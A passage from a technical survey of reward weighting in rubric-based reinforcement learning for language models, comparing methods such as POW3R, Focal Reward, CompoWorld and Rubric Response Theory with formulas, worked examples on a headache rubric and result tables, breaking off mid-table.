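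The theoretical argument is that averaging shrinks variance. Suppose every class has reward variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between any two classes is below $\rho$, and class $m$ has a share $\beta_m$ of the total weight. Then

$$\text{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big) < \sigma^2.$$

With five equally weighted classes and $\rho = 0.4$, the combined reward has at most 52% of the variance of a single class. This roughly agrees with the combined variance of 0.10 mentioned earlier, since the separate classes had variances between 0.16 and 0.20.

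But ARL-RR uses GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by the group's standard deviation. This cancels all of the shrinkage in any group whose rewards vary. Without the division, the class rewards would produce advantages about a third larger on average, and a higher learning rate could have the same effect.

The combined reward should also tie less often than the reward from a single class. It ties only when every class ties or when differences between classes cancel exactly. A single class ties whenever the answers agree on its few criteria, so training on one class should produce more groups without a gradient signal.

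If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, averaging shrinks the noise as well as the differences between answers' scores, so the combined reward isn't necessarily noisier.

ARL-RR nevertheless scored higher in the experiments. Each result is an average over five runs on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Policy | All criteria combined | One class at a time | Seconds per step, combined | Seconds per step, one class |
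|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

The gains were similar with DAPO and GSPO, two variants of GRPO that also standardise rewards within the group, so these runs don't support the variance explanation.

A more plausible explanation is that training on one class prevents criteria in the other classes from suppressing it, in the sense described earlier. The judge also reads a shorter list of criteria at each step, which saves time and may make its verdicts more reliable. Qwen3-32B judged the answers in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gain could reflect its preferences.

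The order of the classes affected the result. In another experiment, the researchers trained briefly on each class before every epoch and continued with the class that gave the best score. When these trials used 30% of the data, the 4B model scored 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five random orders. Training took about 30% longer. Over 15 epochs the search chose every class three times, so it changed the order but not the total emphasis on each class.

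## Changing the weights as the model improves

Fixed weights go out of date during training because, as Tian and colleagues found, there are more and more criteria on which every rollout in a group gets full marks. Reweighting methods recompute the weights from the policy's own rollouts, and most follow one of two rules. A *variance rule* gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. A *headroom rule* gives more weight to criteria that the rollouts often fail, where headroom is the failure rate, $1-p$, and $p$ is the pass rate.

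Both rules reduce the weight of saturated criteria, but they weight hard ones differently. A criterion that one in eight rollouts satisfies has the same variance as one that seven in eight satisfy, but seven times the headroom.

GRPO complicates the comparison because it already gives more influence to criteria whose scores vary. In the update formula, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$, apart from the direction of its gradient. A reweighting rule multiplies this by another factor.

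| Rule | Factor on the weight | Influence under GRPO | Pass rate with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 1/2 |
| Variance | $p(1-p)$ | $p^2(1-p)^2$ | 1/2 |
| Headroom | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)^2$ | 1/3 |
| Squared headroom | $(1-p)^2$ | $p(1-p)^3$ | 1/4 |

A variance rule therefore repeats a preference that GRPO already has, while a headroom rule moves the peak towards harder criteria.

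### Four ways to compute the weights

Discriminative variance weighting (DIVA) is the most direct variance rule. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine the items of a checklist written for each prompt, giving priority to the items that best distinguish the candidate answers. The simplest rule of this kind samples a group of answers, measures each criterion's variance $v_j = p_j(1-p_j)$ and sets the weights in proportion to it. The calculations below use this simplest rule, which ignores hand-set weights.

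POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, keeps the human weight $w_j$ and multiplies it by a factor $\alpha_j$ that stays close to 1. Each criterion of each prompt has its own factor.

1. Set every $\alpha_j$ to 1.
2. After an epoch, compute each criterion's variance from its verdicts and take a slightly smoothed standard deviation, $g_j = \sqrt{v_j + 0.0001}$.
3. Divide $g_j$ by $\bar g$, the average of these values in the criterion's category, weighted by the human weights.
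4. Blend the ratio equally with 1 and clip the result: $\hat\alpha_j = \text{clip}(0.5 + 0.5\,g_j/\bar g,\; 0.67,\; 1.5)$.
5. Move the stored factor a fifth of the way to this target: $\alpha_j \leftarrow 0.8\,\alpha_j + 0.2\,\hat\alpha_j$.
6. In the next epoch, use $w_j\alpha_j$ as the weights within each category and average the categories equally.

If no criterion in a category varies, the target for all of them is 1, so their weights gradually return to the ones humans assigned. Because each category keeps a fixed share of the reward, POW3R can move weight only between criteria in the same category.

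*CompoWorld* uses headroom. It sets

$$w_j = \lambda + (1 - p_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.01,$$

from the pass rates in the current group of eight rollouts and divides the weighted sum by the total weight. It recomputes the weights for every new group and has no hand-set weights. The intended use is tasks for agents that work across several services, where an agent can update a record, forget to send the required notification and still earn most of an evenly weighted reward.

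*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) squares the headroom and measures it differently. It starts from base weights and a judge that compares answers in pairs.

1. For each pair of rollouts, the judge scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
2. The base weights turn these scores into totals. The better rollout gets +1 and the worse one −1, or +2 and −2 if the gap reaches a threshold. A rollout's reward $R_i$ is its sum over all opponents.
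3. Each rollout gets a share $r_i$ proportional to $e^{R_i/10}$, so better answers count for more.
4. A criterion's saturation $P_j$ is its average score across the rollouts, weighted by $r_i$ and divided by 10.
5. The new weight is proportional to $w_j(1-P_j+\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the weights are rescaled to keep their original total.
6. The new weights decide the same comparisons again, and the results become the reward for training.

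In step 4, the best of eight rollouts can count up to 16 times as much as the worst. A criterion that the top-ranked rollouts fail therefore keeps a high weight even if weaker ones satisfy it. The second pass reuses the judge's scores, so it adds only 36 milliseconds to each training step.

### The headache rubric under each rule

All eight headache rollouts satisfy criterion A (emergency symptoms), seven satisfy B (other medicines), four satisfy C (diagnosis) and one satisfies D (diary). The table gives each criterion's share of the weight and its share of the influence under GRPO, where influence is the weight multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The POW3R row is calculated with a single category and with factors that have reached their targets. Focal Reward uses the pass rate to measure saturation, and the two headroom rows omit the small constants.

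| Method | Weight: A | B | C | D | Influence: B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| DIVA (simplest form) | 0% | 23% | 53% | 23% | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| POW3R | 27% | 28% | 36% | 9% | 24% | 68% | 8% |
| Focal Reward | 0% | 3% | 48% | 49% | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| CompoWorld | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% | 6% | 53% | 41% |

For POW3R, the ratios $g_j/\bar g$ are 0.04, 1.38, 2.09 and 1.38. Blending gives 0.52, 1.19, 1.54 and 1.19, and clipping raises the first to 0.67 and lowers the third to 1.5. The saturated criterion keeps over a quarter of the weight, and the ratio of C's weight to B's rises from 1 to only 1.26.

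The headroom rules change the group much more. Focal Reward gives the diary the same weight as the diagnosis, although the clinician gave it only a third as much. CompoWorld gives the diary nearly twice the weight of the diagnosis. Multiplying CompoWorld's headroom by the clinician's weights would reduce the diary's share from 58% to 32%. The diagnosis still has the most influence on the update under every rule, because only one rollout suggests a diary.

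### Results

Cook and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DIVA and report that its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 improved by 11.8%, ahead of single-score reward models and earlier checklist methods. That figure measures the combined effect of the checklists and the weighting, so it doesn't show how much the variance rule contributed.

Tyagi and colleagues better isolated the effect of weighting, because the methods they compared differed only in how the reward combined verdicts. They trained three vision-language models on their own image dataset and three text models on HealthBench, for up to 664 steps. The table gives percentage rubric scores on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

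| Policy and test | Untrained | Static weights | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, images | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, images | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

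POW3R scores an average of 2.2 points higher than static weights. Category balancing alone accounts for 1.0 of those points, and reweighting adds the other 1.2. An all-or-nothing reward, which required every criterion to pass, left all six models within 0.2 points of their starting scores.

Across all metrics, POW3R was best in 24 of 30 comparisons. Eighteen of the 30 used outside vision benchmarks, where the leading methods often differ by only a few tenths of a point. On the image dataset, POW3R also produced more answers that met every required criterion. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the share was 20.2% with POW3R and 18.7% with category balancing. On HealthBench, POW3R led on this measure for only one of three models.

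POW3R also reached given validation scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than whichever alternative was slower, and in 2 to 3.5 times fewer than the faster one. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B passed 48% at step 166 with POW3R and at step 581 with either alternative. These figures come from one model and dataset, and the researchers measured validation scores only every 83 steps.

In the Focal Reward experiments, Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GSPO, using eight rollouts per prompt. They trained separately on 10,000 general prompts and 10,000 science prompts, then averaged the scores on six benchmarks. They tested Focal Reward with two sets of base weights.

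| Model | Equal weights, static | Equal weights, Focal | GPT-4o's weights, static | GPT-4o's weights, Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.49 | 45.68 | 43.25 | 45.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.01 | 60.02 | 58.64 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.47 | 67.91 | 66.36 | 68.86 |

The best Focal version beat the best static one by 1.4 to 2.5 points. More than half of the largest model's 2.5-point gain came from one benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the score rose from 80.2 to 88.7.

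Focal Reward improved results mainly on hard criteria, as a headroom rule should. On criteria where the untrained model scored below 5 out of 10, the pass rate was 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with static weights. On easy criteria, the difference was less than one point in either direction. Answers were also 17–32% shorter, which cut the 7B model's average training step from 282 to 175 seconds.

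An ablation on the 7B model helps explain the result. On the four general benchmarks, static weights averaged 46.1 and Focal Reward averaged 48.6. Counting every rollout equally when measuring saturation, as in the headache table, gave only 46.7. Most of the gain therefore depended on finding what the best answers lack. Computing the focal weights once and freezing them gave 46.0, no better than static weights, so the weights need to be updated as the policy changes.

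Part of Focal Reward's gain may come from how it scores pairs. Moving weight to criteria whose scores vary widens the gaps between totals, so more gaps reach the threshold for a strong win. After reweighting, about 70% of outcomes stayed the same and another 20% changed only in strength, from +1 to +2 or from −1 to −2, so at most about 10% changed direction. A lower threshold with static weights might reproduce some of the gain, but the published comparisons don't include that setup.

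The evidence for CompoWorld's weighting is weaker. Its developers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on example trajectories and then on 1,000 reinforcement learning tasks, once with reweighting and once without. By step 140, the smoothed evaluation score had risen from about 0.63 to 0.76 in the reweighted run and slipped from about 0.68 to 0.67 in the other. If both runs started from the same model, the initial gap of 0.05 must come from noise or a difference in scoring, and it is more than half as large as the final gap.

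Reinforcement learning with the new weights raised scores on eight benchmarks by an average of only 1.2 points. The SkillsBench score rose from 40.9 to 47.7, while the score on a banking benchmark fell from 17.9 to 16.5. The developers attribute most of their model's overall improvement to the training on examples.

### What could explain POW3R's gain

Tyagi and colleagues point to the wider spread of rewards within each group. But GRPO cancels any uniform widening, so only changes in the ratios between the weights of contrastive criteria can affect training.

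In the single-category headache rubric, these changes are tiny. POW3R raises the standard deviation of the rewards by 34%, well within the range that Tyagi and colleagues measured. But if the criteria are independent, the advantages before and after reweighting have a correlation of 0.995. Most of the extra spread comes from taking weight off the emergency criterion, which doesn't change the advantages.

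POW3R can have a larger effect when criteria are grouped into categories. In the earlier example where C shares a category with the saturated A, POW3R raises C's share of the category's weight from 38% to 57% and its share of the reward variance from 34% to 55%. This meaningfully changes what the policy learns and may explain better results where saturated criteria appear alongside useful ones.

The timing of the gains is harder to explain. The factors start at 1, and each belongs to a single prompt, so POW3R is identical to the category-balanced reward until training returns to a prompt. The image dataset has 8,000 training prompts. With eight GPUs, one sample on each and four accumulation steps, a training step covers at most 32 prompts, so the first pass ends at step 250 or later. Yet POW3R was ahead at step 83 and had passed 50% by step 249, while neither alternative reached 50% during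 the whole run.

Either the training code computed the factors differently from the published description, for example from the same rollouts it was about to reward, or the early lead has another cause, such as variation between runs. The full run covers fewer than three passes through the data, so under the published description each factor could change at most twice before its last use, moving only 36% of the way to its target. The reported factors did stay close to 1, with an average standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 within categories.

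POW3R scored higher than category balancing for all six models, which would be unlikely if the two rewards were equally good. But the tables give no error ranges, and it remains unproven that the gain comes from following the variance. Shuffling the factors among the criteria in each category and training again would test this directly. If the gain remained, it would have to come from something else.

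### Weights from gradients

Reweighting can also use the gradients. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained models on mathematics problems with three pass/fail rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They wanted to improve the *Pareto front*, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Fixed weighted sums can miss some of these results because they find only those on the outward-curving parts of the front.

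Their gradient-based method starts from equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient $\nabla J_i$ for each objective.
2. Measure how well it agrees with the sum of all the gradients: $I_i = \langle \nabla J_i, \sum_k \nabla J_k\rangle$.
3. Multiply the objective's weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\mu$ limits the change.
4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and update the policy with the new reward.

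An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large and if learning it helps the others. If every rollout gets the same score on an objective, its gradient is zero and its weight shifts to the other objectives, as under a variance rule. Unlike a variance rule, this method also reduces the weight of an objective that conflicts with the others. In training, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising.

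The method keeps the ratio between two weights bounded if the step sizes have a finite sum. The bound can still be very large, so a developer who needs a minimum weight has to impose one.

With GRPO and Qwen3-8B, the gradient-based method averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.98. Three fixed weightings had about the same accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens per answer. Across three training algorithms, the gradient-based method reached its Pareto front 6.1 steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

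These comparisons used a decaying learning rate and practically no clipping. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues used a constant learning rate and fixed weights that favoured efficiency, and achieved 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.97. Fixed weights in this different training setup matched the dynamic method almost exactly.

Lu and colleagues also tested a second method, which leaves the weights alone. It multiplies every reward by

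$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where $\Delta HV$ is how much the latest validation result enlarges the volume of outcomes that the Pareto front dominates. All rollouts at a step share this number, so GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels it. The GRPO runs with and without it nevertheless differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length. Those differences are a useful estimate of the noise between runs. With RLOO or REINFORCE, the multiplier does change the size of the update and acts like a variable learning rate.

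The practical obstacle for rubrics is computing a separate gradient for each objective. This is manageable with three objectives, and Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the model's middle layers. A rubric with 20 criteria written for one prompt would need 20 gradients, and training might never use those criteria again.

### A different objective

When one policy can satisfy every criterion, reweighting changes only how training reaches that policy, as is often said of these methods, because perfect answers get the highest reward under any positive weights. When criteria compete for space or attention, the changing weights also change which compromise the policy reaches.

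The change has a simple form if we ignore sampling noise and the normalisation of the reward. Let a rule multiply the weight $w_j$ by a factor $f(p_j)$. Then

$$\sum_j w_j f(p_j)\,\nabla p_j = \nabla \sum_j w_j F(p_j), \qquad F(p) = \int_0^p f(t)\,dt.$$

Training with changing weights therefore follows the gradient of a fixed objective, but one that values pass rates differently.

| Rule | Value of pass rate $p$ |
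|---|---|
| Fixed weights | $p$ |
| Headroom | $p - p^2/2$ |
| Squared headroom | $\left[1-(1-p)^3\right]/3$ |
| Variance | $p^2/2 - p^3/3$ |

Under the headroom rules, each further gain on a criterion is worth less than the one before, so these rules favour balanced policies, somewhat like the soft minimum described earlier. Under the variance rule, value is an S-shaped function of the pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 0% to 10% is worth less than a fifth as much as raising it from 45% to 55%, so the policy tends to finish learning criteria it has half learned before it starts on new ones.

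Under the clinician's weights in the headache rubric, suggesting a diary 10 percentage points more often offsets naming the correct diagnosis 3.3 points less often. At the group's current pass rates, the same gain offsets a loss of 2.6 points under POW3R, 4.4 under the simple variance rule, 10 under Focal Reward and 17.5 under CompoWorld. A clinician would be unlikely to accept the trade-offs under Focal Reward and CompoWorld.

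The theory behind Focal Reward doesn't settle which objective is better. Huang and colleagues prove that the best weights are proportional to the base weights times a power of the headroom. But the proof assumes that a criterion's useful signal grows with its headroom in just this way, which is the point in dispute between the two rules.

Reweighting also weakens the response to a lapse. In the earlier example, one headache rollout in eight omits the emergency symptoms but satisfies B and C. The table shows that rollout's advantage under an ordinary weighted sum with each method's weights, again with independent criteria.

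| Weights | Advantage of the answer without emergency advice |
|---|---|
| Fixed | −1.06 |
| POW3R | −0.14 |
| CompoWorld | +0.12 |
| DIVA (simplest form) | +0.21 |
| Focal Reward | +0.48 |

Only fixed weights clearly discourage the answer. POW3R's lower limit of 0.67 on its factors barely keeps the advantage negative, and the other three rules reinforce the omission. The squared headroom of a criterion that seven in eight rollouts satisfy is 1/64, so the 5 points the clinician assigned shrink to 0.08. A simple protection is to keep safety criteria at their original weights and reweight only the rest. Applying Focal Reward's rule only to B, C and D, with their total held at 7 points, gives an advantage of −1.18.

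*MetaRubric* builds such limits into a headroom rule. Its criteria belong to single prompts and provide too few errors to adjust individually, so it pools them into groups by severity class and by how they depend on the facts in the prompt. After each training stage, a separate grading pass measures each group's failure rate $L_g$, and the method updates

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L), \qquad w_k = \omega_h e^{\tau_g},$$

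where $\omega_h$ is the base weight of severity class $h$, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ is the step size. Three constraints keep the weights close to the rubric's priorities. A more severe class must keep a higher weight than a less severe one of the same type, the adjustments must average zero, and no adjustment may exceed the smallest gap between neighbouring classes. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no weight could more than double or halve. A diary suggestion labelled "nice-to-have" could then never outweigh a must-have diagnosis.

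### Criteria that no answer meets

Variance rules treat a criterion that no rollout meets the same as one that every rollout meets, so DIVA's simplest form gives it no weight and POW3R lowers its factor towards 0.67. This does no harm while every rollout fails. But when one first succeeds, POW3R's stored factor still reflects the earlier failures, so the success counts for as little as two-thirds of the criterion's human weight, while criteria that already vary may have 1.5 times theirs.

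CompoWorld and Focal Reward use the current group, so they give the first success close to the largest weight they can. This helps if the success is real, but a rare pass can also be a judge's mistake, and a headroom rule magnifies that too. Neither variance nor headroom can distinguish a real success from a mistake. Item response models of the judge address this problem.

Changing the weights of the criteria cannot help until the policy has its first success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, therefore change the rollouts. They group the criteria from many prompts into shared capabilities and use separate test answers to find the weakest capability for each prompt. If all of those answers get the lowest score on that capability, or very few succeed, they draw half of the training rollouts from a guided version of the policy. The guidance raises the probability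 of words that become more likely when the prompt describes the missing capability. It stops once the policy can succeed without it.

The policy then learns from the guided answers as responses to the original prompt. To correct for the changed sampling, each answer's contribution is multiplied by

$$\omega = \frac{P_0}{\tfrac12 P_0 + \tfrac12 Q},$$

where $P_0$ is the answer's probability without guidance and $Q$ its probability with it. The multiplier can't exceed 2, but it is close to zero for an answer that the unguided policy would almost never write. Guidance therefore makes rare successes appear more often while each one counts for less, and it can do little for behaviour that is entirely beyond the policy. The complete method improved scientific question answering by up to 7.43 points over the starting model, with changes to the credit assignment as well as the sampling.

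### Unstable weights

Weights computed from a small group are noisy. With eight rollouts and a true pass rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The squared headroom is 0.46 if the measured rate is one standard error too low and 0.10 if it is one standard error too high, so a criterion's weight can differ more than fourfold between two groups from the same policy. CompoWorld's unsquared headroom differs about twofold over the same range. The variance is much steadier near 50%, but not near 95%, where most groups of eight contain no failure.

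A moving average reduces this noise but makes the weights slower to respond. POW3R's stored factor moves halfway to a new target after about three visits to a prompt and 90% of the way after about ten, but few rubric runs go through their data that many times.

Delay in updating the weights can also cause oscillation when criteria conflict. Suppose longer answers cover more medical items but break a length limit. The policy learns to be complete, completeness saturates, and the weight moves to brevity. If the weights respond late, the policy keeps shortening its answers after completeness has started to fall. The weight then moves back late as well. Rules that use the current group respond at once. With small steps and accurate pass rates, they climb the fixed objective derived above, so they are less likely to cycle. MetaRubric is more likely to oscillate because it adds up errors from stage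 to stage, although its limits on the adjustments also limit the swings.

A developer can detect oscillation by plotting each category's weight and pass rate together over several hundred steps. Swings in the weight alone suggest sampling noise, which larger groups or pooled estimates reduce. If the pass rate repeatedly follows the weight up and down, the weights are changing too fast for the policy, and smaller adjustments or narrower limits should help. If two requirements truly conflict, choosing a fixed balance between them is better.

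## Telling differences in quality from judge error

Variance rules give more weight to criteria whose scores are more spread out, while ENCORE, the entropy method of Li and colleagues, gives them less. The conflict is clearest for pass/fail criteria, because entropy and variance are both highest when half the answers pass. When half the answers pass a criterion, ENCORE gives it 29% less weight than one that every answer passes.

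### Two kinds of spread

POW3R and DIVA measure the spread among several answers to one prompt, while Li and colleagues' ENCORE measures it over a whole dataset of answers to many prompts. Suppose every answer to half the prompts satisfies a pass/fail criterion and every answer to the other half fails it. The criterion then has the highest possible entropy but zero variance among answers to the same prompt. A criterion that half the answers to every prompt satisfy has the same entropy and the highest possible variance among answers to the same prompt. ENCORE gives these two criteria equal weights, although GRPO can learn only from the second.

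Entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. If a rule's scores are split evenly between 0.8 and 0.9, they have the same entropy as scores split evenly between 0 and 1, but only a hundredth of the variance.

Li and colleagues suggest that high-entropy rules predict preferences badly because widely spread ratings resemble guessing. Weighting criteria by variance assumes that the spread reflects real differences between answers. Either explanation can be true of a particular criterion, and the spread alone can't show which.

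### How judge errors create variance

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, split the variance into two parts. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the judge passes answer $i$, which would show up as a pass rate if the judge graded the same answer many times. The variance of a single verdict $b_i$ is then

$$\text{Var}(b_i) = \text{Var}(q_i) + \text{mean}\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big].$$

The term $\text{Var}(q_i)$ comes from stable differences between answers. The other term comes from the judge changing its verdict on the same answer.

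Suppose every answer satisfies a criterion, but the judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random. Every $q_i$ is 0.9, so the variance is 0.09, all of it from judge error. A perfect judge would produce the same pass rate and variance for a criterion that the policy satisfies 90% of the time. The noisy judge fails at least one answer in 57% of groups of eight, which makes the saturated criterion look contrastive.

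The table applies the same 10% error rate to other criteria. Its last column gives the share of variance that is real if the judge grades each answer five times and the verdicts are averaged.

| True pass rate | Measured pass rate | Measured variance | Real share | Real share, five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 64% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 0.192 | 53% | 85% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.120 | 25% | 63% |
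| 100% | 90% | 0.090 | 0% | 0% |

An error rate of 10% is realistic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B disagreed with the majority on 9–10% of verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17% in medicine and 24% in science.

With errors at this rate, only 35% of the reward variance in the headache rubric would come from real differences between answers, assuming that the group's pass rates are the true ones and the criteria are independent. Criterion A, the emergency advice that all eight answers give, would supply 37% of the variance through errors alone, because it has the largest weight. When the judge wrongly fails A on an answer that satisfies B and C, that answer's advantage falls from +0.96 to −1.06, as if it had omitted the advice. Keeping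 a safety criterion at full weight therefore requires a judge that scores it accurately.

A longer rubric doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell differences in quality from judge error. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that independent judge noise in a weighted sum shrinks in proportion to the effective number of criteria, $W^2/\sum_j w_j^2$, where $W$ is the total weight. This number is 3.3 for the headache rubric and would be 4 with equal weights. But averaging also shrinks the real differences if they are independent across criteria, so the ratio of signal to noise improves only if the criteria tend to pass and fail together because they reflect something shared.

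Rubric judges mostly err by accepting answers they should reject, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). For GPT-4o-mini on science rubrics, wrong acceptances made up 19.8% of all verdicts and wrong rejections 4.4%. If no answer satisfies a criterion, a wrong acceptance looks like the policy's first success.

### Grading the same answer again

Separating the variance due to real differences in quality from the variance due to judge error takes repeated verdicts on each answer. Yin and colleagues had the judge grade each answer in a group of 16 five times on every criterion. From the counts of passes, they calculated the probability that real differences make up at least half the variance of the averaged verdicts. If this probability was below 55%, they dropped the criterion for that group. They always kept criteria with a weight of 8 or more, and any for which they had too little evidence.

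More than 40% of the criteria on HealthBench had unstable verdicts during training. With the filter, Qwen3-4B scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% for a run that averaged five verdicts but kept every criterion. Dropping the same share of criteria at random gave 43.1%, so the gain depended on which criteria were dropped. It also depended on the filter's threshold. The score was 46.7% with a threshold of 40% and 44.6% with one of 70%.

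Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues made the judge choose its most probable output every time, its verdicts became more stable, but agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

### Rubric Response Theory

Verdicts on other criteria can also provide evidence about a verdict. If an answer fails a criterion that most answers pass, the failure is more believable when the answer also does badly on other criteria. Yazdani and colleagues use this evidence in Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which is based on *item response theory*, the model of exam questions mentioned earlier.

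RRT assumes that each answer $i$ has a single quality $z_i$. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is always positive. The probability that the answer passes is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - \beta_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero. The difficulty is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination determines how sharply the chance rises with quality. If the difficulty is 0, raising quality from −1 to 1 raises the pass probability from 16% to 84% with a discrimination of 1, but only from 42% to 58% with a discrimination of 0.2.

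Discrimination can distinguish between two criteria that both have a 90% pass rate. If all of a criterion's failures are random judge errors, good and bad answers fail equally often, and the best-fitting discrimination is close to zero. If the failures are real and occur mostly in poor answers, the discrimination is higher.

The reward is the quality that best explains the answer's whole pattern of verdicts:

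$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \sum_j \big[b_{ij}\ln P_{ij} + (1-b_{ij})\ln(1-P_{ij})\big] - \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is evaluated at quality $z$. The last term comes from assuming that qualities follow a standard normal distribution, and it keeps the estimate finite when an answer satisfies every criterion. GRPO then uses $\hat z_i$ in place of the weighted sum, so the rubric's hand-set weights are not used in training. Satisfying one more criterion always raises the reward if nothing else changes. A criterion that every answer satisfies no longer cancels exactly, because it can change the gaps between the estimated qualities.

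Most criteria belong to a single prompt, which provides too few verdicts to fit two parameters. RRT therefore trains a small network to predict them from the text of the prompt and the criterion. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes eight answers per prompt, and the judge gives one verdict per answer and criterion.
2. The network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
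3. With these fixed, the method finds $\hat z_i$ for every answer and updates the policy.
4. With the qualities fixed, the network takes one gradient step that makes the observed verdicts more probable.

### Why no fixed weights are best

The Fisher information that criterion $j$ provides about quality is

$$I_j(z) = \frac{a_j^2\,\phi(u_j)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u_j = a_j(z-\beta_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. It peaks at $2a_j^2/\pi$ when the answer has an even chance of passing. Halving the discrimination cuts this peak to a quarter, so a criterion with near-random verdicts provides almost no information even at a pass rate of 50%. Variance would be highest there.

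Now let $T$ be any reward computed from the verdicts. Its signal-to-noise ratio compares how fast the expected reward rises with quality to how much the reward varies among answers of equal quality. Yazdani and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\big(\tfrac{d}{dz}\mathbb{E}[T \mid z]\big)^2}{\text{Var}(T \mid z)} \le \sum_j I_j(z).$$

The proof uses the likelihood score, which is the derivative of the log-probability of the verdicts with respect to quality. The slope of the expected reward equals the covariance between $T$ and this score, and the variance of the score is the total information. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound. A weighted sum reaches it only if

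$$w_j \propto \frac{a_j\,\phi(u_j)}{P_j(1-P_j)}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the answer's quality, so the best weights differ between weak and strong answers. The table gives these weights for two criteria with a discrimination of 1.

| Quality of the answer | Easy criterion ($\beta = -1$) | Hard criterion ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.60 | 2.43 |
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 1.60 |

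A result is informative when it is surprising, as when a weak answer passes the hard criterion or a strong answer fails the easy one. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights reaches the bound at every quality level.

However, the loss from fixed weights can be small. In this example, equal weights reach 98% of the bound at a quality of 1. The loss is larger when the criteria differ in discrimination. If both criteria have an even chance of passing but one has a fifth of the other's discrimination, equal weights reach only 69% of the bound. Fixed weights proportional to the discriminations would remove that loss. The theorem concerns small changes in quality and the likelihood score itself, whereas RRT's reward also depends on the assumed distribution of qualities.

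### Results

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, two in science, one in medicine and one covering several domains. On average across them, the model trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the model trained with GRPO on the weighted sum, which met 73.4%. RRT also led by 1.7 points when the score was calculated with hand-set weights, although it had not used those weights in training. On medicine and science, RRT led by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands, including all the harder ones.

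The gain did not carry over to Qwen3.5-2B, where RRT scored 59.2% against 59.4% for GRPO, or to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where RRT scored 53.8% against 53.7%. Each result comes from one training run, so variation between runs could explain part of the 1.7-point gain.

RRT can also reduce the amount of judging. After the judge grades each criterion, RRT updates the estimated qualities and selects the remaining criterion with the most total information about the group. With half the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B trained with RRT scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging, but more than a point below RRT with full judging. On medicine and science, this halved the judge requests and shortened each training step by 24–29%.

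In a separate test, Yazdani and colleagues measured how well different rewards withstand judge errors. They flipped the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean, equally weighted verdicts. Here they fitted RRT's parameters directly to each rubric instead of predicting them from text. The table gives the similarity in percent on the medical data.

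| Corruption level | Equal weights | POW3R | DIVA | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
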